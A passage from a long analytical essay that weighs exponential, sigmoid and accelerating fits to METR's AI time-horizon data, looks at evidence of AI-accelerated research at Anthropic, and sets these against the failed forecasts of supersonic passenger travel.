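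*h* = *γ* *σ*(*δ*₁*d* + *δ*₂), where *σ*(*x*) = *e*^*x* / (1 + *e*^*x*)

Here *h* is a model's horizon and *d* its release date. The function *σ* rises from 0 to 1, so *γ* is the ceiling. A sigmoid is steepest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and flattens after it. METR had also tried a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated that it fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

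The two teams got such different answers partly because they measured errors differently. Both chose the curve with the smallest squared errors, but Ge and colleagues measured each error in raw time for this sigmoid, while METR used logarithms for its exponential. In this invented example, a curve misses one early model and one late one:

| | Measured horizon | Curve's value | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
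|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 4 min | 8 min | 16 | 1.0 |
| Late model | 120 min | 150 min | 900 | 0.1 |

When errors are measured in minutes, the late model's error counts 56 times as much as the early one's, although the curve is off by only a quarter for the late model. The early model's error counts about ten times as much as the late one's when both are measured in doublings. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the few most recent models. Those models span about a year, and almost any smooth curve, including the middle of a sigmoid, looks nearly straight over a stretch that short. A fit in logarithms has to get the ratios right over nearly seven years, and a curve with a constant doubling time does that well.

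In a rough reconstruction, the sigmoid fits the early models poorly. A curve with Ge and colleagues' inflection date that also passes near Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes drops so steeply in earlier years that it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about ten seconds, while METR's figure was over five minutes. This is a very large error on METR's logarithmic axis, but measured in minutes it is no larger than a five-minute error for GPT-5.

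Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about five and 18 minutes. The sigmoid fits more closely, but it is probably fitting some of the noise, since it passes within five minutes of most of the measurements and METR's interval for GPT-5 was several hours wide. It also has three adjustable numbers, compared with two for the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors, and that they tested both only on the data used to fit them.

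Logarithms are the better choice here because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. But they give GPT-2, which could do tasks of a few seconds, as much influence as GPT-5, and a forecaster may reasonably doubt that GPT-2's result helps much in predicting 2027.

### Staggered advances

Ge and colleagues had a second, more interesting model, which separates two sources of progress. One is the base model, which improves with more data and greater size. The other is reasoning, meaning extra training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024. The two abilities multiply:

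*h* = *γ*₁ *b* (1 + *γ*₂ *r*)

Both *b* (base) and *r* (reasoning) are sigmoids that depend on the release date, and *r* is zero for a model without reasoning. Suppose base ability has levelled off at a horizon of 30 minutes. If the reasoning factor in brackets then rises from 1 to 6, the horizon still grows to three hours. Someone who looks only at the total sees steady growth and misses that base ability has stopped improving.

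The fitted sigmoid for base ability has its inflection point at 21 November 2024, and the one for reasoning has its inflection point at 6 June 2026. The projected total stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials and flexible curves in place of the two sigmoids, but the sigmoids had the smallest errors when measured in minutes.

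They support the idea with a theorem about any number of such technologies. Let *k* sigmoids have inflection points a time *α* apart, with *α* at least 2, and multiply them:

*f*(*x*) = *σ*(*x* − *α*) × *σ*(*x* − 2*α*) × … × *σ*(*x* − *kα*)

Before any of the *k* factors levels off, they all grow exponentially, and their product grows like *e*^(*kx*). Between the first and last inflection points, the product is roughly exp(−(*α*/2)(*k* − *x*/*α*)²). After the last inflection point, it stays between ¼ and its ceiling of 1.

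In the middle phase, growth slows each time a technology levels off. With three technologies and an initial doubling time of four months, the doubling time becomes about six months after the first levels off and 12 after the second, and growth stops after the third. A series of separate advances can therefore look like one long exponential unless someone checks whether the doubling time is getting longer.

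METR's doubling time has become shorter since 2019. The theorem cannot account for this speedup, because all its technologies grow from the beginning. The two-part model can, because reasoning contributes nothing at first and then rises quickly. But the speedup in that model requires a new technology, and the model does not determine when the next one will arrive. Ge and colleagues leave open whether to expect another advance as large as reasoning, which they say is a question for people who know the field.

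### What happened to the ceiling

The simple sigmoid levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, so its inflection date determines its ceiling. On its old tasks, METR measured horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. The curve must therefore pass through roughly 100 minutes at its inflection in early June and level off near 200 minutes.

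When the paper came out, METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, above that ceiling, but Ge and colleagues' data ended with a model released a few days before Opus 4.5. The measurement was not decisive, because its interval began below three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, was much harder to reconcile with the ceiling. Understanding AI gives its horizon as 12 hours, twice that of the leading model two months earlier, and even the bottom of METR's interval, five hours, is above the ceiling.

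The two-part model held up slightly longer, but its forecasts were also too low. It follows METR's exponential until July 2026, when a seven-month doubling time starting from GPT-5's 138 minutes gives about seven hours. Mythos Preview already had a time horizon more than twice that long in the spring. METR's original line was too low as well, so a forecaster who trusted the exponential but used the seven-month doubling time would have made much the same mistake about 2026.

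Ge and colleagues said their goal was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible and asked people to check the competing curves against later data. But they also concluded that growth was "plateauing or possibly linear", a stronger claim that the next model contradicted. Their modest claim has held up better, because the 15 points could not exclude a plateau, at least for someone who measured errors in minutes.

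The exception for breakthroughs weakens the theory, because anyone can explain a horizon of 12 or 40 hours after the fact by saying there must have been another breakthrough. To make the theory testable, its supporters would have to say beforehand what counts as one.

### Lindy's law

The blogger Scott Alexander responded to Ge and colleagues' paper in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He agrees that every exponential trend must end, but complains that forecasters keep predicting it will end right when they make their forecast. The paper is his main example, and he also cites official forecasts of birth rates and solar power.

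Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate when an epidemic will slow down. For trends that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If all you know about a geyser is that it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is quite likely. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for you to have arrived in the last hour before the next eruption.

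In its usual mathematical form, a trend that has lasted *t* years has a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of lasting at least another *s* years. The probability that it ends within that time is

*P* = 1 − *t*/(*t* + *s*) = *s*/(*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, the chance is one half, so the median remaining life equals the trend's age. Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

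That figure depends heavily on the starting date and on the assumed distribution of lifetimes. Alexander assumes a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail, but admits that he doesn't know what this means for AI. The general formula is 1 − (*t*/(*t* + *s*))^*a*, and he uses *a* = 1. However, he states the law as a claim about how long a process continues "on average". With *a* = 1 the average is infinite, because a few trends would last extremely long. The average remaining life equals the trend's age only if *a* = 2.

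| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years, *a* = 1 | Same, *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

The last row matters most for anyone who uses the faster doubling time. Alexander applies Lindy's law to the time before a trend changes shape, counting from its last change. METR's line became steeper in 2024, so a forecaster who extends the recent pace is relying on a trend about two years old. By that law, the trend has an even chance of changing within two more years, possibly by speeding up.

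A trend also needs to last only until it reaches the target. At the 3.6-month pace, month-long tasks are about a year away, and a two-year-old trend has a 2/3 chance of lasting that long. At the seven-month pace, they are two years away, and the seven-year-old trend has a 7/9 chance. Both figures assume *a* = 1. These odds are decent, but they get worse quickly for more distant targets. Even the seven-year-old trend has a 59% chance of ending within ten years.

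The law also assumes that we are looking at a trend at a random point in its life. But people started paying attention to METR's chart because it had been rising impressively, and it is hard to say how that should change the odds. Forecasters also know roughly what data centres cost and how fast companies are building them, and that information should count for more than the age of a trend.

Alexander ends by arguing that anyone who says AI will never reach some particular level should either explain what will stop it or accept Lindy's law. This is fair, but anyone who expects the trend line to continue for another decade has the same burden of proof, since that forecast also conflicts with Lindy's law.

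### Testing curves on data they have not seen

Forecasters can test a curve by fitting it to only the earlier data and checking its predictions against the later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of AI ability. Two were METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a test in which models write code with only five attempts and no outside tools.

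Epoch compared eight kinds of curve. The slowest-growing was a straight line, which for METR's horizon means a constant doubling time. The fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a definite date. For METR's data, the first test used only models released by January 2024. Epoch then added models one at a time, refitted every curve each time, and compared each curve's predictions with the results of models released over the next six months.

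On three measures, a single straight line since 2023 did worse than accelerating curves. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best overall. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML a single line did best, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Epoch's test of predictions six months ahead is better evidence than a curve's fit to the data used to draw it, and the result counts against a slowdown before April 2026. It is weaker evidence about a future plateau, because none of Epoch's eight curves levels off as a sigmoid does, although two could bend downwards at one point. A six-month test also can't distinguish an exponential from a sigmoid whose bend is two years away. Several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, so Epoch could not settle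 on a growth rate. When such curves are extended a few years, they give very different dates for reaching the same level.

Another drawback of using the pair of lines to forecast is that nobody could have drawn the one for reasoning models in the summer of 2024, when no such models existed. Epoch's test usefully rewards forecasters for adapting quickly to a new kind of model, but it does not help anyone foresee the next kind.

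Some of the recent speed may also be temporary. Progress sped up as companies put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. This training started as a small share of their computing power, so they could increase it much faster than the total. Once it makes up a large share, it can only grow as fast as the total does. Epoch adds that its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and this kind of training works best. Progress in other areas may not have accelerated.

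### The same progress on three axes

Whether growth looks exponential also depends on what the vertical axis measures. In the table below, the horizon of an invented model series doubles every four months. The last column gives the success rate predicted by METR's formula, with a slope of 0.6, on tasks that take a person eight hours.

| Month | Horizon | Doublings since the start | Success on eight-hour tasks |
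|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 min | 0 | 8% |
| 8 | 2 hours | 2 | 23% |
| 16 | 8 hours | 4 | 50% |
| 24 | 32 hours | 6 | 77% |
| 32 | 128 hours | 8 | 92% |
| 40 | 512 hours | 10 | 97% |

The three columns describe the same models, but the horizon grows exponentially, the number of doublings grows linearly, and the success rate follows a sigmoid that is nearly flat by the end. Someone who saw only the success rate might report that progress had stalled in the third year, even though the horizon was still doubling at the same rate.

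Whether a curve has an inflection point also depends on the axis. On a logarithmic axis, a sigmoid like the one Ge and colleagues used has none. It bends downwards from the beginning, and 6 June 2025 is just the date when its growth rate has fallen to half its initial value.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, concludes that nobody can say whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" without a scale whose steps represent equal amounts of improvement, like degrees Celsius. He argues that no such scale exists for AI ability. A small rise in a benchmark score may greatly change what people can do with a model, or barely change it. For a hard mathematical problem, the first correct proof is what matters, and solving the problem more reliably adds little. For payroll software, an improvement from 99% to 99.99% may make the program usable.

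This is a strong objection to claims about the general speed of AI progress, but the choice of scale doesn't affect whether software will complete half of some set of month-long tasks by a certain date. The scale still affects which curve looks natural to extend, so a forecaster should check whether the prediction holds on a different scale. For example, a straight line through the success rates in the first three rows would reach 100% in about three years, while METR's formula never reaches it.

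### Lines that bend upwards

So far the alternative to a steady exponential has been a slowdown. The authors of *AI 2027* considered the opposite. In one version of their model each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take

*d* (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n* − 1)) = 10*d* (1 − 0.9^*n*)

However large *n* becomes, the total never exceeds 10*d*. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

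A blogger who writes as titotal attacked this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One of the main complaints was that the curve had little support in the data or in theory, and that its shape largely decided the answer. The starting point barely matters, as this comparison of the time needed to reach 167 hours shows:

| Starting horizon | Constant four-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
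|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 months | 22 months |
| 1 minute | 53 months | 30 months |
| 1 second | 77 months | 35 months |

If each doubling of task length takes less time than the last, a system that can manage only one-second tasks reaches month-long ones 13 months after a system that starts at one hour. The difference would be nearly four years if every doubling took the same time. Measurements of today's models therefore have little influence on a forecast that assumes faster and faster doublings, which is a serious fault in a method supposed to be based on them.

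The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and revised their model, but defended its general shape. They argued that a system able to do everything people can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite horizon, which a constant doubling time never reaches. The horizon must therefore grow faster than exponentially at some point for AI to match people completely. They also expected longer tasks to need fewer new skills, since someone who can manage a two-month project can usually manage a four-month one. The first argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right figure. As Naam notes, the forecasters have since updated their forecasts.

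Progress could accelerate if AI helps researchers build the next AI system. To look for this effect, METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal records, including results from unreleased models.

The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. If the time horizon also grew 1.9 times as fast, going from 16-hour tasks to month-long ones would take about six and a half months instead of 12.

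The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, admitted that this makes METR's work harder to check. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter, since much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, but outsiders could have debated it.

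The headline figure also makes the visible evidence look clearer than it is. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the figure may be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors.

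A one-time jump can also make a trend line look steeper. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph without the smaller Sonnet models. The points closely matched a jump when Mythos, a larger family of models, arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Most of the acceleration remains after separating out the jump, but a forecaster who extends the line should not count the jump again every year.

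METR's own horizon chart doesn't show the speedup, since its doubling time for recent models was slightly longer in November 2026 than in January. The two results don't contradict each other, because METR changed the tasks between those dates, and its chart includes other companies' models and leaves out unreleased ones. But together they make it risky to assume that Anthropic's 1.9 applies to AI progress in general.

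The forecast depends on what is causing the acceleration, because only some causes reinforce themselves. METR is confident that Anthropic did not simply increase its training compute faster than before, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It bases this partly on interviews and non-public data. In informal polls, staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considers very weak evidence. METR's first trial with open-source developers supports that caution. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano can explain much of the acceleration by faster growth in spending and other inputs. If they are right, the trend line could straighten again when spending growth slows, whereas if AI is responsible, better models should speed up work on their successors.

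In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that even METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. At the recent pace, the 3.4 doublings needed to reach a working month would take about that long. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

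## The forecast of supersonic passenger travel and what became of it

In 1964, faster airliners also seemed to face no serious bottlenecks. Scientific American's *The Supersonic Transport* (1964) called passenger aircraft that fly at 2,000 miles per hour technologically feasible and named economical operation as the chief problem. In a passage reprinted in the magazine's *Supersonic Aircraft for Transport, 1964* (2014), the article said there was "no valid technical or economic reason why the trend should not continue" into supersonic speeds (faster than sound). More than sixty years later, no airline flies that fast, and people who distrust trend lines cite the case as a warning about AI.

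### Fifty years of doubling

Cockburn (1968) wrote in *A New Phase in Aviation?* that the speeds of both military and civil aircraft had doubled every decade for more than 50 years. The table shows the fastest aircraft of each period beside the airliners.

| Period | Speed record | Airliners' cruising speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1910s | 100 mph (1912) | almost 60 mph (1914) |
| 1920s | 200 mph (1921) | Ford Tri-Motor, about 90 mph |
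| 1930s | 400 mph (1931) | Douglas DC-3, about 180 mph |
| 1940s | faster than sound (1947) | large propeller airliners, about 340 mph |
| 1950s | 1,526 mph (1959) | de Havilland Comet, about 500 mph |
| 1960s | 2,070 mph (1965) | large jets, about 570 mph |
| 1970s | 2,193 mph (1976) | large jets, about 570 mph; Concorde, 1,320 mph |
| 2020s | 2,193 mph, still the 1976 record | large jets, about 570 mph |

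Ammous's *Slowdown* (2017) collected the records from the international federation that certifies them. The 1947 flight is a special case because a bomber carried the rocket-powered Bell X-1 into the air and released it. The first airliner speed comes from Tipton's *Scheduled Passenger Flight*, and the rest come from *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* on AVweb. AVweb describes the older airliners mostly by how much faster each was than the one before, so their speeds here are estimates, calculated backwards from the Comet's speed.

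The Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. If airliner speeds had doubled every ten years from then on, they would have reached 1,000 mph in 1962 and 2,000 mph in 1972. By 2003 they would have reached 17,400 mph, fast enough to orbit the Earth. But airliners in 1964 already flew about as fast as they do now. The optimists of 1964 were extending a trend that had just ended. Scott Alexander complains about the opposite mistake, that forecasters keep announcing the end of a trend too early.

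### How forecasters extended the line

Ralph Lenz, who worked on forecasting for the US Air Force, used the speeds of combat aircraft to predict those of airliners in his 1962 report *Technological Forecasting*. Air forces reached each new speed first, and civil manufacturers later used the same engines and knowledge. A forecaster who knows the lag between the two can predict airliner speeds from combat aircraft that already exist, without guessing how the speed curve will continue.

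Ammous puts the lag at two to three decades. A pilot first flew faster than sound in 1947, so passengers should have done so between 1967 and 1977. Concorde, a British-French supersonic airliner, began service in January 1976, within that range. By the same rule, the 1976 record of 2,193 mph should have become an ordinary passenger speed between 1996 and 2006, but it did not.

*Methods of Technological Forecasting* (Hetman, 1977), a report for NATO, describes the weaknesses of the method. The lag is hard to measure because the two kinds of aircraft rarely reach exactly the same speed. More importantly, a forecaster needs a reason to think that progress in one kind causes progress in the other, or that both have a common cause. Air forces and airlines had both wanted speed for decades, but air forces would accept losses that no airline could have survived. The US Air Force bought 128 B-58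 bombers, which could fly at twice the speed of sound, and by 1963 accidents had helped reduce the fleet to 95.

Hetman also shows a forecast of combat aircraft speeds that uses a sigmoid instead of an exponential. Its ceiling is orbital velocity, 17,400 mph, which the chart calls the natural limit. The actual record stopped at about an eighth of that. A forecaster who expected speeds to level off would still have been badly wrong, because they leveled off far below the limit that physics suggested.

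The most extreme extrapolation came from G. Harry Stine's 1961 magazine article *Science Fiction Is Too Conservative*. *STINE* (Broderick, 1997) quotes its claim that "manned vehicles will be able to achieve near-infinite speeds by 1982". Stine's curve rose faster than an exponential and became vertical at a definite date, like the accelerating version of the *AI 2027* model. It passed the speed of light before then, although physicists had known for half a century that no vehicle could. Stine suggested that a major scientific breakthrough must be coming. For the energy, he relied on another curve, which projected that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the sun generates.

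Broderick thinks the article was deliberately provocative, but he also points out that Stine mistakenly joined the histories of four or five different technologies into one line and treated the line as if it had its own momentum. Professional forecasters did something similar with "envelope curves", which touch the top of each successive technology's sigmoid. Hetman's example runs from trains and cars through aircraft and rockets to interstellar spacecraft. The method assumes that a better technology will always arrive before the old one is exhausted.

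Stine's curve for computing held up better. According to *PREDICTION* (Sullivan, 1996), Stine expected computers to have as many circuits as the human brain by 1970, using a guess of four billion for the brain. The date was much too early, but Sullivan credits him with foreseeing the exponential growth of computing. Anyone reading the article in 1961 would have seen steep curves for both speed and computing, and could not have told from their shapes alone that speed was about to level off while computing would keep growing for decades.

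Cockburn did better by asking what had produced the trend. He wrote in 1968 that the causes of the exponential growth had changed and that prediction needed a new basis. Flying faster no longer made transport more efficient overall, although there were good designs at about 0.8 and 3 times the speed of sound. He correctly expected slower aircraft to remain the mainstay for many years, but wrongly expected demand for supersonic flights to grow on long international routes.

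### Five hundred aircraft by 1990

Governments and companies used forecasts of this kind to plan very expensive projects.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| British government committee | 1959 | a market for 150 to 500 supersonic airliners |
| US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 1960s | up to 500 sold by 1990 |
| British Aircraft Corporation | late 1960s | 200 to 250 Concordes |
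| Grayden Paul of Lockheed | 1972 | growing demand, even for airliners at four times the speed of sound |
| Richard Ferris, president of United Airlines | 1976 | 500-seat supersonic jets on United's international routes by 2026 |

AVweb reports the FAA's figure, and *Horizon* (1972) reports Paul's. Ferris's forecast comes from Gizmodo's *United's President Predicted in 1976 the Airline Would Fly Supersonic Jets* (2026). His is the hardest to excuse, because by 1976 the United States had cancelled its own supersonic airliner and banned supersonic passenger flights over land. But Concorde had begun carrying passengers only a couple of months earlier, and Ferris knew his industry well enough to predict that the government would deregulate the airlines, which it did two years later.

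Airlines backed the forecasts with options and orders. At one point they held options on more than 100 Concordes, and Ammous reports 122 orders for Boeing's supersonic 2707 by 1969. Boeing designed its slower 747 with an upper deck because it expected airlines to use the plane for cargo once passengers moved to supersonic jets. The 747 then became the world's most popular large passenger jet.

The forecasts of cost and schedule were no better. In December 1962, The Engineer put Britain's half of the cost of developing Concorde at £75–80 million, or at most £160 million for both countries. It forecast a first flight in 1966 and aircraft ready for service in 1970. Concorde first flew in 1969, entered service in 1976 and cost just over £1 billion to develop. Inflation explains some of the increase, but the designers also had to redesign the aircraft several times as its weight grew.

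### Booms, votes and fuel prices

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a pressure wave that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. The wave follows the aircraft while it stays supersonic, so everyone along the route hears the boom. For six months in 1964, the FAA had jets fly over Oklahoma City to see whether people would get used to the booms. Arena Magazine's *The Dream of Speed* (2024) reports 1,253 booms and 9,393 interviews. Residents had reason to tolerate the noise, since a quarter of the city's jobs were in aircraft manufacturing.

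By the end, a slight majority of residents found the booms more than a little annoying. Most still said they could accept eight a day indefinitely, but between a fifth and just over a quarter said they could not. Arena Magazine, which regrets the loss of supersonic travel, emphasizes the majority who could. But one flight from New York to Los Angeles would have exposed about 10 million people to its boom. If a quarter of them had objected as strongly, that route alone would have had 2.5 million opponents.

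The American project also had engineering problems. Boeing won the government's competition in 1966 with a design whose wings swung outwards for landing and backwards for fast flight. The mechanism made the aircraft heavier, so it needed more fuel and bigger engines, which made it heavier still. Boeing gave up the moving wings in 1968. The later version would have weighed 100,000 pounds more than a 747, carried two-thirds as many passengers and cost twice as much to buy. When the government demanded quieter engines in 1969, Boeing said it no longer planned to put the aircraft into production.

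Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in March 1971, after the government had spent more than $800 million on it. In 1973 the FAA banned supersonic passenger flights over land, and that year's oil crisis sharply raised the price of jet fuel. Nearly every airline cancelled its Concorde orders. Britain and France had signed a treaty with no exit clause and could not easily leave the project, so their state airlines took the aircraft at a steep discount.

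Fourteen Concordes entered service. British Airways had expected to fly each of its Concordes 7.5 hours a day but averaged 2.6, and every route except London to New York lost money. The airline later made an operating profit by keeping mainly that route and raising fares, but that figure excludes the cost of developing and building the aircraft. A Concorde crash near Paris in July 2000 killed 113 people. Air travel slumped after the attacks of September 2001, maintenance was about to become more expensive, and British Airways and Air France retired their Concordes in 2003. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, made only 55 passenger flights, according to Ammous.

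### Why the line stopped

Supersonic passenger travel was physically possible. Concorde made about 50,000 flights and crossed the Atlantic in half the usual time. But the physics of supersonic flight made it expensive. A thin, swept-back aircraft flies well at high speed but poorly at the low speeds needed for takeoff and landing. Passengers and cargo could make up only about 6% of Concorde's weight, compared with 20% for a 747, and with 2% less range it could not have crossed the Atlantic. Concorde used an estimated five to nine times as much fuel per passenger as a slower airliner.

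Few people flew on Concorde because the fares were so high. In its early years, a one-way ticket between Washington and London cost about $775, while an ordinary return ticket cost $256. Concorde therefore cost about $650 more each way and saved roughly three and a half hours, or about $185 for each hour saved. The average American worker earned about $5 an hour at the time.

Airlines had found that they could compete on efficiency and price instead of speed. AVweb estimates that engines and airframes have become a third more efficient since 1970, while planes fly at about the same speed. According to Arena Magazine, a return ticket from New York to London cost $550 in 1970, or about $4,500 in today's money, and now sometimes costs less than $550. Air travel therefore kept improving after speeds stopped rising, but a chart of speed does not show those improvements.

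Ammous disputes this explanation. He argues that the richest and busiest travellers would pay thousands of dollars to save four hours, that airlines had placed plenty of orders, and that Virgin offered to buy the whole Concorde fleet in 2003 but the two governments refused. He blames government planning, which let public opinion decide the fate of an industry that private firms might have improved step by step. The ban shrank the market, and government ownership kept the project going without customers. But most of the orders were options that airlines had the right to cancel, and they cancelled them. Virgin's bid suggests only that the company expected to make money from aircraft that others had already paid for.

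A later American programme faced obstacles other than the boom. In the 1990s NASA and several manufacturers developed technology for a 300-seat airliner that would fly at 2.4 times the speed of sound. They assumed that it would go supersonic only over water, so the boom and the ban hardly mattered. NASA still cancelled the programme in 1999, because the aircraft would not have met future limits on engine noise near airports and could not compete on cost per seat. The boom probably kept the market small, but removing it would not have been enough to make supersonic airliners viable.

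The economics of passenger travel don't explain why the speed record stopped rising, because air forces don't depend on ticket sales. Heat was one obstacle. The A-12, an American spy plane, needed a year and 66 flights to progress from twice to three times the speed of sound, and when it first cruised slightly above that speed, its wiring disintegrated. Lindy's law would have helped a forecaster modestly in 1964. The trend was then 61 years old, so the law gives a 16% chance that it would end within the next 12 years, as it did.

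### New attempts

Companies have continued to promise supersonic passenger aircraft. AVweb reported about a decade ago that Aerion planned to deliver a supersonic business jet by 2020, but Aerion closed in 2021 without building one. The best-known company still trying is Boom Supersonic, which had raised more than $700 million by 2024. Its small test aircraft, the XB-1, first flew in March 2024 and passed the speed of sound in January 2025. Boom wants to build an airliner called Overture that would fly at 1.7 times the speed of sound, slower than Concorde.

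NASA and Lockheed Martin have built an experimental plane, the X-59, whose shape should turn the sonic boom into a much quieter thump. It first flew in October 2025. The law may also change, since in June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land and replace it with rules based on noise.

None of this has yet produced a passenger service, and Gizmodo considers one unlikely in the near future. Boom has 130 orders and options, some from Ferris's old airline, which is about as many as Boeing had for the 2707. Changing the law would open up more routes, and computer simulation has made design cheaper, but an Overture would still burn more fuel per passenger than its slower competitors.

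### Comparing airliners with AI that writes programs

The comparison is most useful for showing that a capability can exist without being widely adopted. METR's time horizon, like the speed record, measures the best that anyone has achieved under favourable conditions. Businesses, like airlines, also care about cost, reliability and everything else that has to happen before a customer benefits. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap between the code developers write and the software they release.

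Improving one part of a job also has limited value if the other parts stay the same. If a traveller spends seven hours in the air and four hours getting to, through and from the airports, halving the flight time shortens the whole trip by only 32%. Brooks and Meyer made the same point about coding.

Another similarity is that long trends often consist of several technologies, each of which levels off, as in Ge and colleagues' model of AI progress. Propellers gave way to jets, but supersonic airliners did not replace slower ones. Aviation shows that the next technology may work without being worth using. It doesn't show that this usually happens, because doubters chose the example knowing how it ended. Chess programs, which progressed past the human level, are an equally real example of a trend that continued.

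The analogy is much weaker on cost. Concorde's development cost, divided among 14 aircraft, comes to about £70 million each. With 200 aircraft it would have been £5 million each, but every aircraft would still have needed expensive materials, maintenance and fuel. Another copy of a program, by contrast, costs almost nothing, so a company can spread the cost of writing it over millions of users.

Running the AI system that writes the program costs money, however, as Sumner's bill for translating Bun shows. Whether AI stays cheaper than a person depends on how quickly its cost grows with the length of the task. In an invented example, AI does a 16-hour task for 1% of what a person would charge. If doubling the task length also doubles the AI's cost, that cost stays at 1% of the human price at any length. If each doubling multiplies the AI's cost by five, the factor by which Concorde's speed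 increased fuel use, a month-long task costs 22% of the human price, and AI stops being cheaper at about three months. We cannot tell from time horizons alone which case is closer to the truth.

Concorde also disturbed people on the ground with its sonic boom, even when it worked properly. Software has no comparable physical effect, so an AI system can write a payroll program without disturbing people who will never use it. Bad code can harm outsiders, for example when a security flaw exposes their data, but better testing or proof can reduce that harm. Governments may still restrict AI for other reasons.

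Programmers can also adopt AI more gradually than airlines could adopt supersonic aircraft. An airline had to buy a whole aircraft and find routes it could fly, while a programmer can use AI for one function and write the next by hand. And faster aircraft did little to help engineers design even faster ones, whereas METR thinks AI is already speeding up Anthropic's development of new models.

Concorde is therefore weak evidence that software cannot learn to write programs as well as people. The aircraft reached the forecast speed close to the date Lenz's method gives, and passengers flew on it for 27 years. A similar failure in programming would be a system that completes month-long projects in tests but costs too much to run or check, so companies use it for a few special jobs and keep their programmers for the rest.

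## How technology forecasts have scored, including forecasts of automatic programming

Supersonic travel is only one case, so a better way to judge technology forecasts is to collect many of them, including the dull ones, and count how many came true. A few researchers have done this. The share they counted as true ranges from 14% to about 80%, partly because they disagreed about what coming true means.

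### Counting hits and misses

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research group, published *The Year 2000*. A biographer of Kahn, quoted by the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, considered it the most important work in futurology. The book lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by the end of the century. They were right about pocket telephones but wrong about artificial moons to light large areas at night.

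Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists rate Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts. The panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, meaning that the innovation had appeared before the century ended. Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident, because they had called all 100 very likely and should have expected perhaps 80 or 90 to happen. About 80% of their forecasts in computing and communications were correct, but every other field scored below about 50%. One plausible reason is that computing had a steady trend to extend and most other fields had none.

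Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed these forecasts and Albright's scoring of them, is wary of concluding much from such studies. In his 2019 essay *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* he pointed out that most old forecasts are too vague to score without interpretation. Few include a probability, so scorers can't tell how confident the forecasters were. Researchers also rarely compare forecasters with a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change.

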